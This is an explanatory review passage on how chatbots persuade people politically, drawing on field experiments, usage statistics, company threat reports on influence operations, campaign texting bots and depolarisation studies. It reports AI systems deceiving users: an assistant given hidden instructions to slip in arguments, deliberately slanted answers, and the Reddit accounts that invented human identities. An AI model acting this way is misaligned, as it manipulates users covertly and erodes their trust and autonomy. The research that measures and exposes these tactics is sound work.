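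Timing seems to matter too. The survey measured the overt conversation's effect within minutes, whereas a stealth remark might have been weeks old. About a quarter of the people who took the final survey had, in the previous 24 hours, held a conversation that offered an opening to mention basic income. Among them, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the overt effect. When Velez and colleagues widened the window to seven days, the estimate dropped to 0.087 SD. The effect may fade quickly, but people's own behaviour determined who was in these groups, so other differences between the groups could explain the drop.

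Having more persuasive conversations with the assistant didn't visibly increase persuasion. The researchers replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings they would later give the assistant. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. With effects this small, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of repetition.

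The assistant also argued one side better than the other. It usually made the case for basic income directly, but when arguing against it, the assistant often began by acknowledging the benefits. People who had opposed basic income moved by 0.057 standard deviations, and people who had supported it moved by 0.022. The overt conversation moved supporters more than opponents, so supporters weren't simply harder to persuade.

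### What users noticed

The hidden instructions changed people's opinion of the assistant more than their opinion of basic income. The stealth group agreed more strongly than the control group that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each).

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company trying this would risk losing customers, but their data support that only weakly. The stealth group trusted the assistant as much as other participants did and sent about as many messages during the eight weeks. Payment may have kept dissatisfied participants in the study, so the experiment can't show how many real customers would leave.

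A company could persuade users more by making its chatbot argue more forcefully, but users would be more likely to notice. People who had the overt conversation rated it 1.55 SD higher than a neutral chat on how much it tried to persuade them, about twelve times the difference with the stealth instructions. Forceful replies may also be less pleasant to read. The researchers took 437 messages that had led the stealth assistant to mention basic income and generated new replies using the overt instructions. A reward model trained to predict users' preferences scored the stealth reply higher in 67% of the pairs.

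The experiment's design probably made stealth persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Opinions on the topic should move easily, and the researchers paid people to keep talking and added features that encouraged conversations about the economy. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

Other features of the study could have led it to underestimate the effect. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained, and a determined company could also train its model to persuade or have it draw on biased sources. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive material. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small. Their sample was also more Democratic and more politically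 engaged than registered voters in general.

### How often people bring up politics

A chatbot has the best chance to persuade when the user starts the political conversation. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic. Its *Elections and AI in 2024* covers all uses of Claude that year. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 American conversations from one week in late September, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the newsletter Free Systems, uses a public dataset from April and May 2026 that sorts conversations into much narrower topics.

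| Period | What counts | Share of use |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 overall | Election-related activity | under 0.5% |
| Weeks before the 2024 US election | Election-related activity | just over 1% |
| April and May 2026 | Politics and public records | about 0.5% |
| Late September 2026 | Politics, policy and social issues, broadly | 5.75% |
| Late September 2026 | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Late September 2026 | Asking whom or what to vote for | about 0.01% |
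| Election Day 2026 | Politics, broadly | about 10% |
| Election Day 2026 | Elections or voting | more than 5% |

The categories differ, so the rows don't form a single trend. The September and Election Day figures for elections or voting are the most comparable, and they rise tenfold in about six weeks. Interest also rose around primaries. In eight states that held them in May, politics took up about 20% more of people's conversations than Free Systems would have expected from the trend in states that voted later.

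In the spring, politics ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Almost half of the political conversations ended in an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. On the assistant that Velez and colleagues built, 0.74% of conversations were about the midterms, 0.3% about immigration and 0.04% about abortion, even though participants used it during an election campaign and had agreed to take part in research.

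A small share of conversations can still involve a good many people. Participants in the field experiment averaged about 65 conversations each in eight weeks. If 0.51% of conversations concern elections and everyone is equally likely to start one, the chance that a person has at least one in 65 is:

1 − (1 − 0.0051)⁶⁵ ≈ 28%

The chance is about 0.6% for requests about whom to vote for, which occur at a rate of 0.01%. The true shares are probably lower, because politically interested people start a disproportionate number of these conversations and ordinary users may talk to a chatbot less than people who are paid to.

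Surveys count people directly, but according to Free Systems, pollsters rarely ask Americans about political use, even though about half of American adults now use chatbots. A British survey of 2,499 people by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters, or 32% of chatbot users, used chatbots for politics in the week before the 2024 general election. Those figures are much higher than the political shares of conversations, partly because a survey counts someone who asked a single political question the same as someone who asked many. People may also misremember what they asked. Claude's users, who mostly use it for work and schoolwork, may also differ from the users of ChatGPT or Gemini.

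Free Systems quotes a New York Times report from July 2026 about voters who photographed their ballots and asked chatbots to help fill them in. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interviewed Robert Siebelink, a 54-year-old Democrat in California who turned to Claude because the ballot listed 61 candidates for one office. Others told the paper that using AI made them more confident in their votes. Velez told the Inquirer that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search instead, but that the tools were becoming more accurate. He warned that the tools probably favour candidates who get more local press coverage and post more on social media, because those candidates' positions are easier to find.

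Anthropic reports that people asking about elections mostly wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial elections and on ballot measures. Voters know little about these contests to begin with. Lin and colleagues' election experiments found by far the largest shift on a Massachusetts ballot measure that few people had followed. The conversations most likely to change a vote are therefore rare overall but concentrated in the contests where a chatbot has the most influence.

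### Slanted answers to people's own questions

A chatbot can influence people without bringing up a subject itself, by giving one-sided answers to their questions. Velez and colleagues tested this in a shorter experiment before their main one. For about a week in July 2026, they gave their assistant one of two hidden instructions that applied only when a user mentioned social media. It was either to argue that social media is good for mental health and not volunteer any harms, or to present both sides. The researchers then paid participants to discuss social media with it.

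People whose assistant had the one-sided instruction moved 0.17 SD further toward its position than people who got balanced answers. That is about five times the effect of eight weeks of remarks about basic income. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and 0.03 SD after nine weeks, when it could have been due to chance.

The slanted assistant mostly changed what people thought was true. They agreed less that heavy social media use harms young people and that scientists consider social media harmful, each by 0.18 to 0.19 SD. Their support for banning social media for children under 16 hardly changed. Slanted answers can therefore change people's beliefs about the evidence without changing the policy they prefer, at least in the short run. The researchers didn't preregister this experiment. They also compared the slanted assistant only with a balanced one, so the results don't show what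 effect either would have compared with no conversation.

Writing assistants can also shift people's opinions. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one answer. Their posts leaned toward that answer, and so did their own opinions in a survey afterwards. In a 2025 study by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats consulted a chatbot while forming opinions on obscure political topics and dividing a city's budget. Each person used a liberal, conservative or unmodified chatbot. Those with a slanted chatbot tended to move toward its side, even when it opposed their own party.

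In these experiments, as in ordinary use, people were trying to get something done, and the slant came with the help they had asked for. But the researchers chose the subject and made sure everyone worked on it, so the results are little help in estimating how many people would encounter such a slant in a normal week. The researchers also instructed the models to take a side. The slant that researchers measure in commercial chatbots is usually milder, but it can affect answers on many subjects for as long as someone uses the product. None of these experiments measured the effect of months of mild slant.

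### Do laboratory results overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues think that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because nobody can force users into a persuasive conversation. They cite the media researcher Felix Simon, who argues that everyday use may offer few openings for persuasion. In a September 2026 article for the news site Transformer, Simon called AI a worryingly good persuader but advised readers not to panic yet. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose trials produced many of the large effects, also wrote that it was unclear how far people would voluntarily keep up demanding political discussions with AI outside a survey.

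If chatbots follow the pattern found in older research on persuasion, their effect in everyday use will probably be small. Many people avoid political news when they have something else to watch. Those who seek it out tend to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions are the hardest to change. In a 2018 review of 49 field experiments on campaigning, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found minimal effects on how people voted in general elections. Psychologists noticed as early as the 1950s that persuasion works better in experiments than in everyday life.

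Even a small persuasive effect may be worth seeking. Velez and colleagues describe the 0.034 SD effect of stealth persuasion as comparable to the effect of campaign advertisements on how favourably people view a candidate. Campaigns spend heavily on advertisements, whereas a company could add a paragraph to its chatbot's system prompt at almost no cost.

A small effect could also matter in a close election. If a fifth of voters used the same assistant and it changed the votes of 1% of them, all in the same direction, 0.2% of all voters would switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would change by 0.4 percentage points. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by less than 0.3 points. But 1% is probably too high for a presidential election. It comes from an experiment with a hypothetical vote on basic income, an issue chosen because opinions on it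 should be easy to change, and the result couldn't be distinguished from zero. Most voters know far more about presidential candidates than about basic income.

Growing use is a stronger reason to expect change. In late September about one in 200 American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and on Election Day more than one in 20 were. Anthropic says that more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any earlier American election. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust and feel attached to them, but the evidence so far is thin. In the field experiment, people who already trusted the assistant moved 0.060 SD and the others 0.021, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

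The two sides disagree more about which situation matters than about the measurements. The field experiment is the best evidence available on what happens when a company slips arguments into unrelated conversations, and it suggests that laboratory results overstate the effect about tenfold. It is much weaker evidence about a voter who asks a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar ballot measure an hour before voting. That voter has chosen the topic, wants an answer and has little time to forget it, so the exchange is more like a laboratory conversation than a passing remark about basic income.

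Nobody appears to have measured how much slanted chatbot answers shift votes in everyday use. A direct test would give randomly chosen voters slanted answers about a real contest, which raises an ethical problem because it could change the election result. Researchers could instead test whether a balanced chatbot or a list of official sources leaves voters better informed, but that wouldn't show how much slanted answers affect votes. A mock ballot from a state where the participants don't live would avoid the ethical problem, but it would also remove their reason to care about the answer.

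## How have campaigns, governments and covert operators used political text from chatbots?

Campaigns, governments and covert operators were using chatbots to write political text before researchers could say how well it persuades. Their use of it in 2025 and 2026 is well documented, but its effect on opinion is not, because nobody running a real operation appears to have published a comparison between people who saw the text and similar people who didn't.

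### What the companies' threat reports describe

Much of what outsiders know about covert use comes from the AI companies, which can see what suspicious accounts type and publish case studies of the ones they ban. OpenAI grades many of its cases on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far material spreads but not how many people it persuades. Ben Nimmo, who now investigates influence operations for OpenAI, devised the scale. In Category One, the material stays on one platform and nobody outside the operation picks it up. In Category Three, it is on several platforms and has reached some real audiences. Category Four means that established media have carried it, Category Five that a public figure has amplified it, and Category Six that it has led to a policy response or a call for violence.

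| Operation | Likely origin | Main use of ChatGPT | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs | China | Social media posts and cartoons | One |
| Vague Focus | China | Posts for an invented news outlet | Two (low end) |
| International Burke Institute | Russia | Posts promoting a supposed think tank | Three (low end) |
| Bogus Bylines | Iran | Articles by invented journalists | Four |
| Dark Clark | Russia | Reports to superiors, some forgeries | Five |

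Tech and Tariffs got little or no engagement, according to OpenAI. Vague Focus had one sizeable account, with 17,000 followers, but OpenAI suspects that the operators took over an older account along with its audience. OpenAI (2025) followed up on a Russian operation called Stop News and found that its main X account had 172 followers and had never got more than four reposts. Its YouTube channel, with an AI newsreader, had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared or cited them elsewhere.

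The International Burke Institute claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. Its promoters wrote their prompts in Russian and asked ChatGPT to remove any linguistic signs of this from the posts, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on the institute's website, 34 were copied from elsewhere, including a study of migration credited to a food scientist. One text mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition", which suggests machine translation, since *svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light". Typical posts got few views, though the related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

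The last two cases in the table, from October 2026, are the first that OpenAI has rated high-impact, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026). In one of them, Dark Clark, Russian operatives said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet covered one such event, a Polish outlet wrote about it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

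That effect is real, but AI contributed little to it. The operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a small part of the work. They also claimed credit for events they hadn't caused, so their own reports are poor evidence of success. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a research centre that the same operation ran in Latin America. Its local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and they wrote much of its output themselves.

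Bogus Bylines relied more on AI. The Iranian accounts invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to pitch them to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, nearly 100 of these articles were published or republished by about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The same accounts also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write anything authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. It is unknown how many people read the articles or what they thought afterwards.

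These reports don't show how common such operations are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers influence operations among other harms, describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Each company also sees only what happens on its own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes Chinese "cyber special operations" with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI learned of these operations because someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about them. OpenAI would have no such record of an operator who used only local models, and the most skilful operations are the least likely to appear in any report.

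### More articles and more letters

An older case, DCWeekly, comes closer to measuring what AI adds. The website, which has ties to Russia, began using a language model in 2023 to rewrite other outlets' stories. Morgan Wack, Linvill and two colleagues reported in 2025 that it then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. But the experiment gave participants the articles to read, so it didn't test whether the website could attract readers itself.

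Officials are a more promising audience because their staff are supposed to read what the public sends. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails on policy issues, some written by students and the rest by GPT-3, to some 7,000 American state legislators. Legislators were less likely to answer the GPT-3 emails, but by less than two percentage points. A reply shows that an office believed the email came from a constituent, but it doesn't show that the email changed the legislator's vote.

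Public consultations are also vulnerable to machine-written comments. In 2019 a student named Max Weiss submitted 1,001 of them to a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of the total, and later withdrew them. People who tried to tell them from genuine comments did no better than chance. Comments can also be faked on a large scale without a language model. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments the Federal Communications Commission received on net neutrality in 2017 were fake. Many of those reused the same wording, which makes a campaign easier to spot, whereas a language model can word every comment differently. Officials could treat a large number of distinct letters as a sign of strong feeling when each letter took some effort to write, but that inference is now much weaker.

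### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested covert persuasion on people who hadn't agreed to take part. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the comments, which Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release. The archive contains 1,532 comments by 33 accounts.

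For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, used a language model to pick the best in a knockout contest, and posted the winner after a random delay. Some replies were generic, some were personalised, and some came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas. The personalised replies used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their posting history. The models' instructions were not to prioritise ethical considerations.

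In a draft paper that they later withdrew, the Zurich team claimed delta rates of about 18% for personalised replies, 17% for generic ones and 9% for the third set, compared with about 3% for human comments. The publicly reported totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account are consistent with this, since an average account posted 46 comments, which would mean a rate of 13% to 26%. But the comparison with people wasn't randomised. Human users choose which posts to answer and often quickly write just a line or two, whereas the AI comments had a median length of about 226 words and each was chosen over 15 other drafts. A delta is also a public courtesy, not only a report of a changed mind, and nobody measured the posters' opinions before or afterwards.

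The experiment had already ended when the researchers told the moderators about it on 17 March 2025, although people often describe it as having been stopped. The moderators made it public on 26 April. Users objected to the lack of consent, the profiling and the invented identities, some of which involved personal trauma. They also pointed out that the researchers couldn't be sure the accounts they had persuaded belonged to people. Reddit banned the researchers' accounts, and its chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The lead researcher received a formal warning.

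Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model label the tactics in each comment. Two people checked 400 of its labels for reasoning errors and agreed with about 95% of them. Almost 43% of comments claimed an identity for the author, such as a profession or an experience. About 65% appealed to personal experience, which a language model doesn't have, and 75% cited outside sources. Disagreement appeared in 93% of comments and some concession in 73%, so most contained both. Most human counter-arguments in earlier samples from the forum made no claim to authority.

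Jaidka and Ahmed report that 46% of comments targeted an identity, but their examples include comments that merely mention "teenagers" or "American tourists", so this figure overstates the personalisation. They also counted cues to faulty reasoning, most commonly the use of a vivid case as evidence of how often something happens (44%). They did not link any tactic to deltas, so the analysis doesn't show which of the accounts' methods worked. The released data also don't identify the model behind each comment.

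### What fluent text changes for an operator

The clearest change is in cost. If a comment takes 100 tokens and a model costs $10 per million tokens, a million comments would cost $1,000. A person paid $5 an hour to write 30 comments an hour would need more than 33,000 hours to write as many, at a cost of about $167,000.

Language is less of a barrier too. The Burke Institute's operators gave themselves away in text that ChatGPT hadn't written, such as a Telegram profile that promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". Models also make it easier to keep a persona consistent. The Iranian operation's seven invented journalists lasted up to 15 months. A model with notes on each one's background and style can keep each one consistent however often the staff change. Finally, a model can answer objections in many conversations at once.

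None of this gives an operator an audience. When OpenAI published its first cases in 2024, KQED reported Nimmo as saying that AI increased the volume of propaganda and improved translation but didn't solve the main problem, distribution. An operator still needs real followers and accounts that platforms don't delete. The operations that spread furthest relied on other organizations' reach and the trust people already had in them. The Iranians used existing news outlets, and the Russians used schools and an education authority's name. OpenAI found that planting stories in established media appeared to reach more people than running fake social media accounts.

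Using a commercial chatbot also creates a record. Linvill observed that the Russian operatives used one to save themselves paperwork, and that doing so helped get them caught.

### Would a swarm of AI personas be different?

In January 2026 Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and some twenty co-authors warned in *Science* about "malicious AI swarms", large groups of AI personas that remember past conversations, pursue a common goal and vary their wording to hide their coordination. The personas could test messages, see which ones spread and adjust with little human help. The main danger would be a false consensus. People take cues from what others around them seem to believe, so a hundred apparently independent personas might influence them more than a single eloquent one.

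The Reddit experiment makes part of this plausible. Its accounts argued in public for four months, and the forum's members learned that they were using AI only when the researchers told them. But the setting was unusually favorable, because people who post on r/ChangeMyView are asking for replies and are likely to read them. On an ordinary social network, few people read a new account's posts. The Iranian comments were plentiful and easy to produce, but hardly anyone responded. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that came closer to a swarm, with invented American personas and code to automate logins and replies on several platforms. Their posts didn't spread to any meaningful extent either.

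A swarm also needs many accounts that appear unconnected, and platforms can look for shared devices, payment details and timing even when the text looks genuine. This is less of an obstacle in a small discussion. In a thread with 40 genuine comments, ten fake ones make up a fifth of the total, while faking a fifth of a national debate would take millions of comments. The warning therefore seems most credible for small forums, local issues and public consultations, and least credible for presidential elections. No publicly known swarm has been shown to change opinion, although a successful one would be hard to detect.

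### Campaigns that text voters

Before the 2026 midterms, American campaigns openly used AI to hold conversations with voters, which covert operators have mostly not done. A person usually writes and sends the first text message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. These conversations were newer than campaigns' other uses of AI. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) lists products for both parties that write fundraising emails, compile files on opponents and generate hundreds of versions of an advertisement.

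The best-documented case is the April 2026 election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court. A group called Defend Our Courts, working with the company Convos, texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. The messages came from a self-described "virtual assistant" that offered to answer questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 10,000 people replied (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). Convos says the assistant relies only on the group's own data, which presumably refers to the facts it can use, not to its pretraining.

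Fewer than 1% of recipients replied. Even if the conversations won over 10% of those who did, the share of opponents who switched in the Canadian and Polish experiments, they would have gained about 1,000 votes, or one for every 1,100 people texted. Taylor won by a wide margin, so the assistant can hardly have decided the race. Nobody has published a measurement of its effect.

Another vendor's figures are similar. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that his firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. He said 5% to 10% of people respond, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more messages. The response rate may be higher than one per hundred because some people got several texts, or because the firm doesn't count every reply as a conversation. Convos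 had worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and wanted more than 100 in 2026. By July it had roughly half that number.

These figures come from companies promoting their own products, and they describe how much the products were used rather than how much they persuaded people. There is also reason to expect a smaller effect than in the laboratory, because Convos tells campaigns to send a sentence and a question instead of several paragraphs. In the 2026 contest with human experts, AI lost its lead over debaters when its replies were short and slow, although Convos does promise an answer within 30 seconds.

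Besides trying to persuade voters, the chatbots record what each one cares about, and campaigns use this to plan later messages. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win does similar work for progressives without such bots, thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, because a chatbot may give false information or be coaxed into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice.

### How voters judge campaigns that use AI

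A campaign that persuades a few people with AI could lose the goodwill of many others. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested this with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Participants named an issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to talk to them about it. The description varied at random in two ways. The campaign used either a human or an AI chatbot, and it wanted either to inform people or to persuade them. The table gives the change that each produced on scales from 1 to 7:

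| Judgement | AI instead of a human (US / UK) | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach is acceptable | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| It has a positive impact | −0.44 / −0.31 | −0.30 / −0.31 |
| It threatens my freedom to decide | +0.19 / +0.27 | +0.87 / +0.79 |
| I would avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 / +0.50 | +0.42 / +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 / +0.48 | +0.38 / +0.40 |
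| Willing to take part | +0.02 / −0.03 | −0.18 / −0.23 |

People disliked the use of AI about as much as they disliked an open attempt to persuade them. Persuasion felt more like a threat to their freedom, while AI did more damage to the organisation's reputation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted that the combined negative effect would be larger than the sum of the separate effects. They found no sign of that in America, and in Britain the combined effect was smaller than the sum on four of the six measures.

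AI made no detectable difference to whether people said they would take part. In Britain, though, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to a chatbot, perhaps because disagreeing with a machine is less awkward. This fits Convos's claim, reported in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, that some voters talk longer when they know they are texting with an AI, though the company calls its evidence anecdotal.

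Participants spent about 20 seconds reading a description and never talked to anyone, so a real conversation might soften or harden these judgements, depending on how it went. The penalties are moderate, at roughly 0.4 standard deviations for acceptability, but they could apply to everyone who hears that a campaign uses chatbots, while only about one recipient in a hundred has a conversation that might win them over. That may be why, as Santalucia admits, his clients prefer not to talk about using chatbots. Some states already require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with a machine.

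### Who gains influence?

Hackenburg and colleagues worry that a campaign with access to the most powerful AI could beat rivals with a stronger case or more talented advocates. This advantage looks small for now, because rival campaigns can rent the same commercial models, and the leading ones mostly differ in persuasiveness by a few points.

Money matters more for reaching people than for producing arguments. At an assumed three cents per text message, the Wisconsin effort would have cost $33,000, or about $3.30 for each person who replied. That is close to the $3.68 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid through advertisements on Meta. When good arguments cost almost nothing, every side has them, and the side that can afford to deliver more of them still has the advantage. Defend Our Courts had raised $5 million for an earlier race in Pennsylvania.

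Small groups still gain something from chatbots. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, told CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI", but his campaign used chatbots to text voters as another way to make people feel heard. A candidate with few volunteers can now answer every question, in any language, and a tenants' group can draft a competent submission to a consultation without hiring a lobbyist. These gains are greatest where there is already an audience, such as an official who has to read the comments. They shrink if better-funded opponents flood the same inbox.

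The companies that run the models have a different kind of power, because they decide what their chatbots will argue for. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Few people would object to that refusal, but a company could use the same control to help one party's campaigns a little less than another's. A small campaign that rents a finished product from a vendor usually can't avoid the company's decisions, but operators with the skill to run a downloadable model can, as the Chinese operation did with its local models.

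## Do chatbots push people apart, pull them together or make them think alike?

Rival campaigns can use the same few models, and people in every party can ask the same chatbots about politics. Small effects on individuals could therefore add up and change how a whole society disagrees. Forecasts differ on the direction of that change, partly because people use "polarisation" to mean different things.

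### Distance, hostility and variety

*Distance* is how far apart people's policy views are. Suppose Democrats' average support for a policy is 70 on a scale from 0 to 100 and Republicans' is 30, a gap of 40 points. If a chatbot moves both groups five points toward the middle, the gap shrinks to 30. If it instead moves everyone five points in the same direction, for example to averages of 75 and 35, the gap stays at 40. A chatbot that consistently leans one way can therefore shift public opinion without bringing the parties closer together.

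*Hostility* is how much supporters of one party dislike the other. Political scientists call it affective polarisation, and often measure it by asking people how warmly they feel toward each party and subtracting one rating from the other. Hostility can rise while people's policy views stay the same.

*Variety* is the range of positions, reasons and wordings in circulation. It can shrink even if distance and hostility don't change, for instance if people on each side all start giving the same reasons in the same words.

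### Closer views, same opinion of opponents

In the 2024 experiments by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or teachers' politics and made those views a few points more moderate. The researchers also asked whether people on the other side were reasonable and deserved respect. No method clearly improved the answers on immigration, and only the two conversational methods did on teachers' politics. In many of those conversations GPT-4 had argued for tolerating different views, so that argument, rather than the change in participants' own views, may have improved their answers.

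An earlier study by the same team found the reverse. A language model helped people who disagreed about gun regulation reword their messages to one another. Their respect for the other side rose, but their policy views didn't change. Nautilus' *AI Can Help Democracy* describes the effect as modest and quotes Ethan Busby, one of the researchers, as saying it is comparable to the effects in other conversation experiments. How far apart people's views are and how hostile they feel can evidently change separately, so measuring one in a trial is a poor guide to the other.

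In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hostility directly. They had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each discuss an issue of their choice with GPT-4.1 in September 2025. The chatbot claimed to support one party or the other, and either shared the participant's view or opposed it. The researchers compared the other versions with the one that claimed to support the participant's own party and shared their view.

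The most effective version was a chatbot from the other party that agreed with the user. It reduced the hostility measure by 5.3 points from an average of 47.5. People felt 4.3 points warmer toward the other party and 1.0 points cooler toward their own. The gap they saw between the two parties on the issue also shrank by 9.6 points from an average of 49.5, although their own positions hardly moved. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them reduced hostility by 3.1 points, but mainly because people liked their own party less, which is probably not the result most advocates of political dialogue want.

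When 1,627 of the participants answered again at least four weeks later, almost every difference had gone, except that people whose own side's chatbot had disagreed with them still felt further from their party on the issue. The conversations that reduced hostility were less satisfying, so people might not seek them out.

Other experiments found broadly similar short-term effects. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,960 American partisans. Brief chats with a chatbot representing the other party corrected misperceptions and made people warmer toward that party and more willing to talk to its real supporters, though the gains partly faded. The AI may not be necessary, however. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), conversations with an AI partner reduced hostility no more overall than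 tasks without AI did. Arguing for one's own side with the AI worked better than arguing for the other side, perhaps because people resent defending a view they reject.

Chatbots can also bring people's political views closer together when designed to do so. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2026), Hruschka and Appel had chatbots argue against the most polarised views of 1,035 people, and those views became less extreme. Johannes Walter built a chatbot to moderate opinions on American support for Ukraine. According to *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025), the effect was weaker after a month but still there. However, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), an exploratory study of 336 people, suggests that those with extreme views may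 become more entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them.

A person can also keep an opinion but hold it less firmly. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people talked to GPT-4, which tried to strengthen their view, tried to weaken it or discussed something non-political. The weakening conversations reduced people's confidence for up to 21 days, while the strengthening ones had no detectable effect. *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, by Sevi and Mekik, apparently describes the same project and reports a drop of about 4 percentage points. Part of the difference may come from the scale, because someone who starts out 90% confident can rise by only 10 points but can fall by 90.

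People may also listen to a chatbot more readily than to a political opponent. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes four experiments in which Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek gave participants the same argument against their own position, but told some that a person had written it and others that AI had. People were more open to the argument when it was labeled as AI-written, and in the fourth experiment they also felt less animosity toward the other side. They assumed that AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. That assumption is useful both for calming a debate and for misleading people. In separate research by Robb Willer and colleagues, AI-written messages moved people most when they already supported the policy, which would widen the gap between supporters and opponents.

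### AI as a mediator

Instead of arguing with people one at a time, a model can help a group to talk. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who emphasised communication as a route to mutual understanding. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
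2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winner or a few leading drafts.
5. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised one.

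A round on one question takes about 15 minutes. In the original trials, participants endorsed the AI-written statements more than those by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The simulated election contributed most to this result, more than the quality of the drafting model. The first statements represented majorities and minorities roughly in proportion to their size, but the statements revised after the critiques gave minorities more than their share. A group might want that, but it should know that it happens. A statement can also win wide approval by being vague, so high endorsement doesn't prove that people have settled their disagreements.

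A more modest use is to prepare people before they meet. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) placed 1,173 Americans in groups of three to discuss a policy such as work requirements for Medicaid. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason, but offered no arguments of its own. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video.

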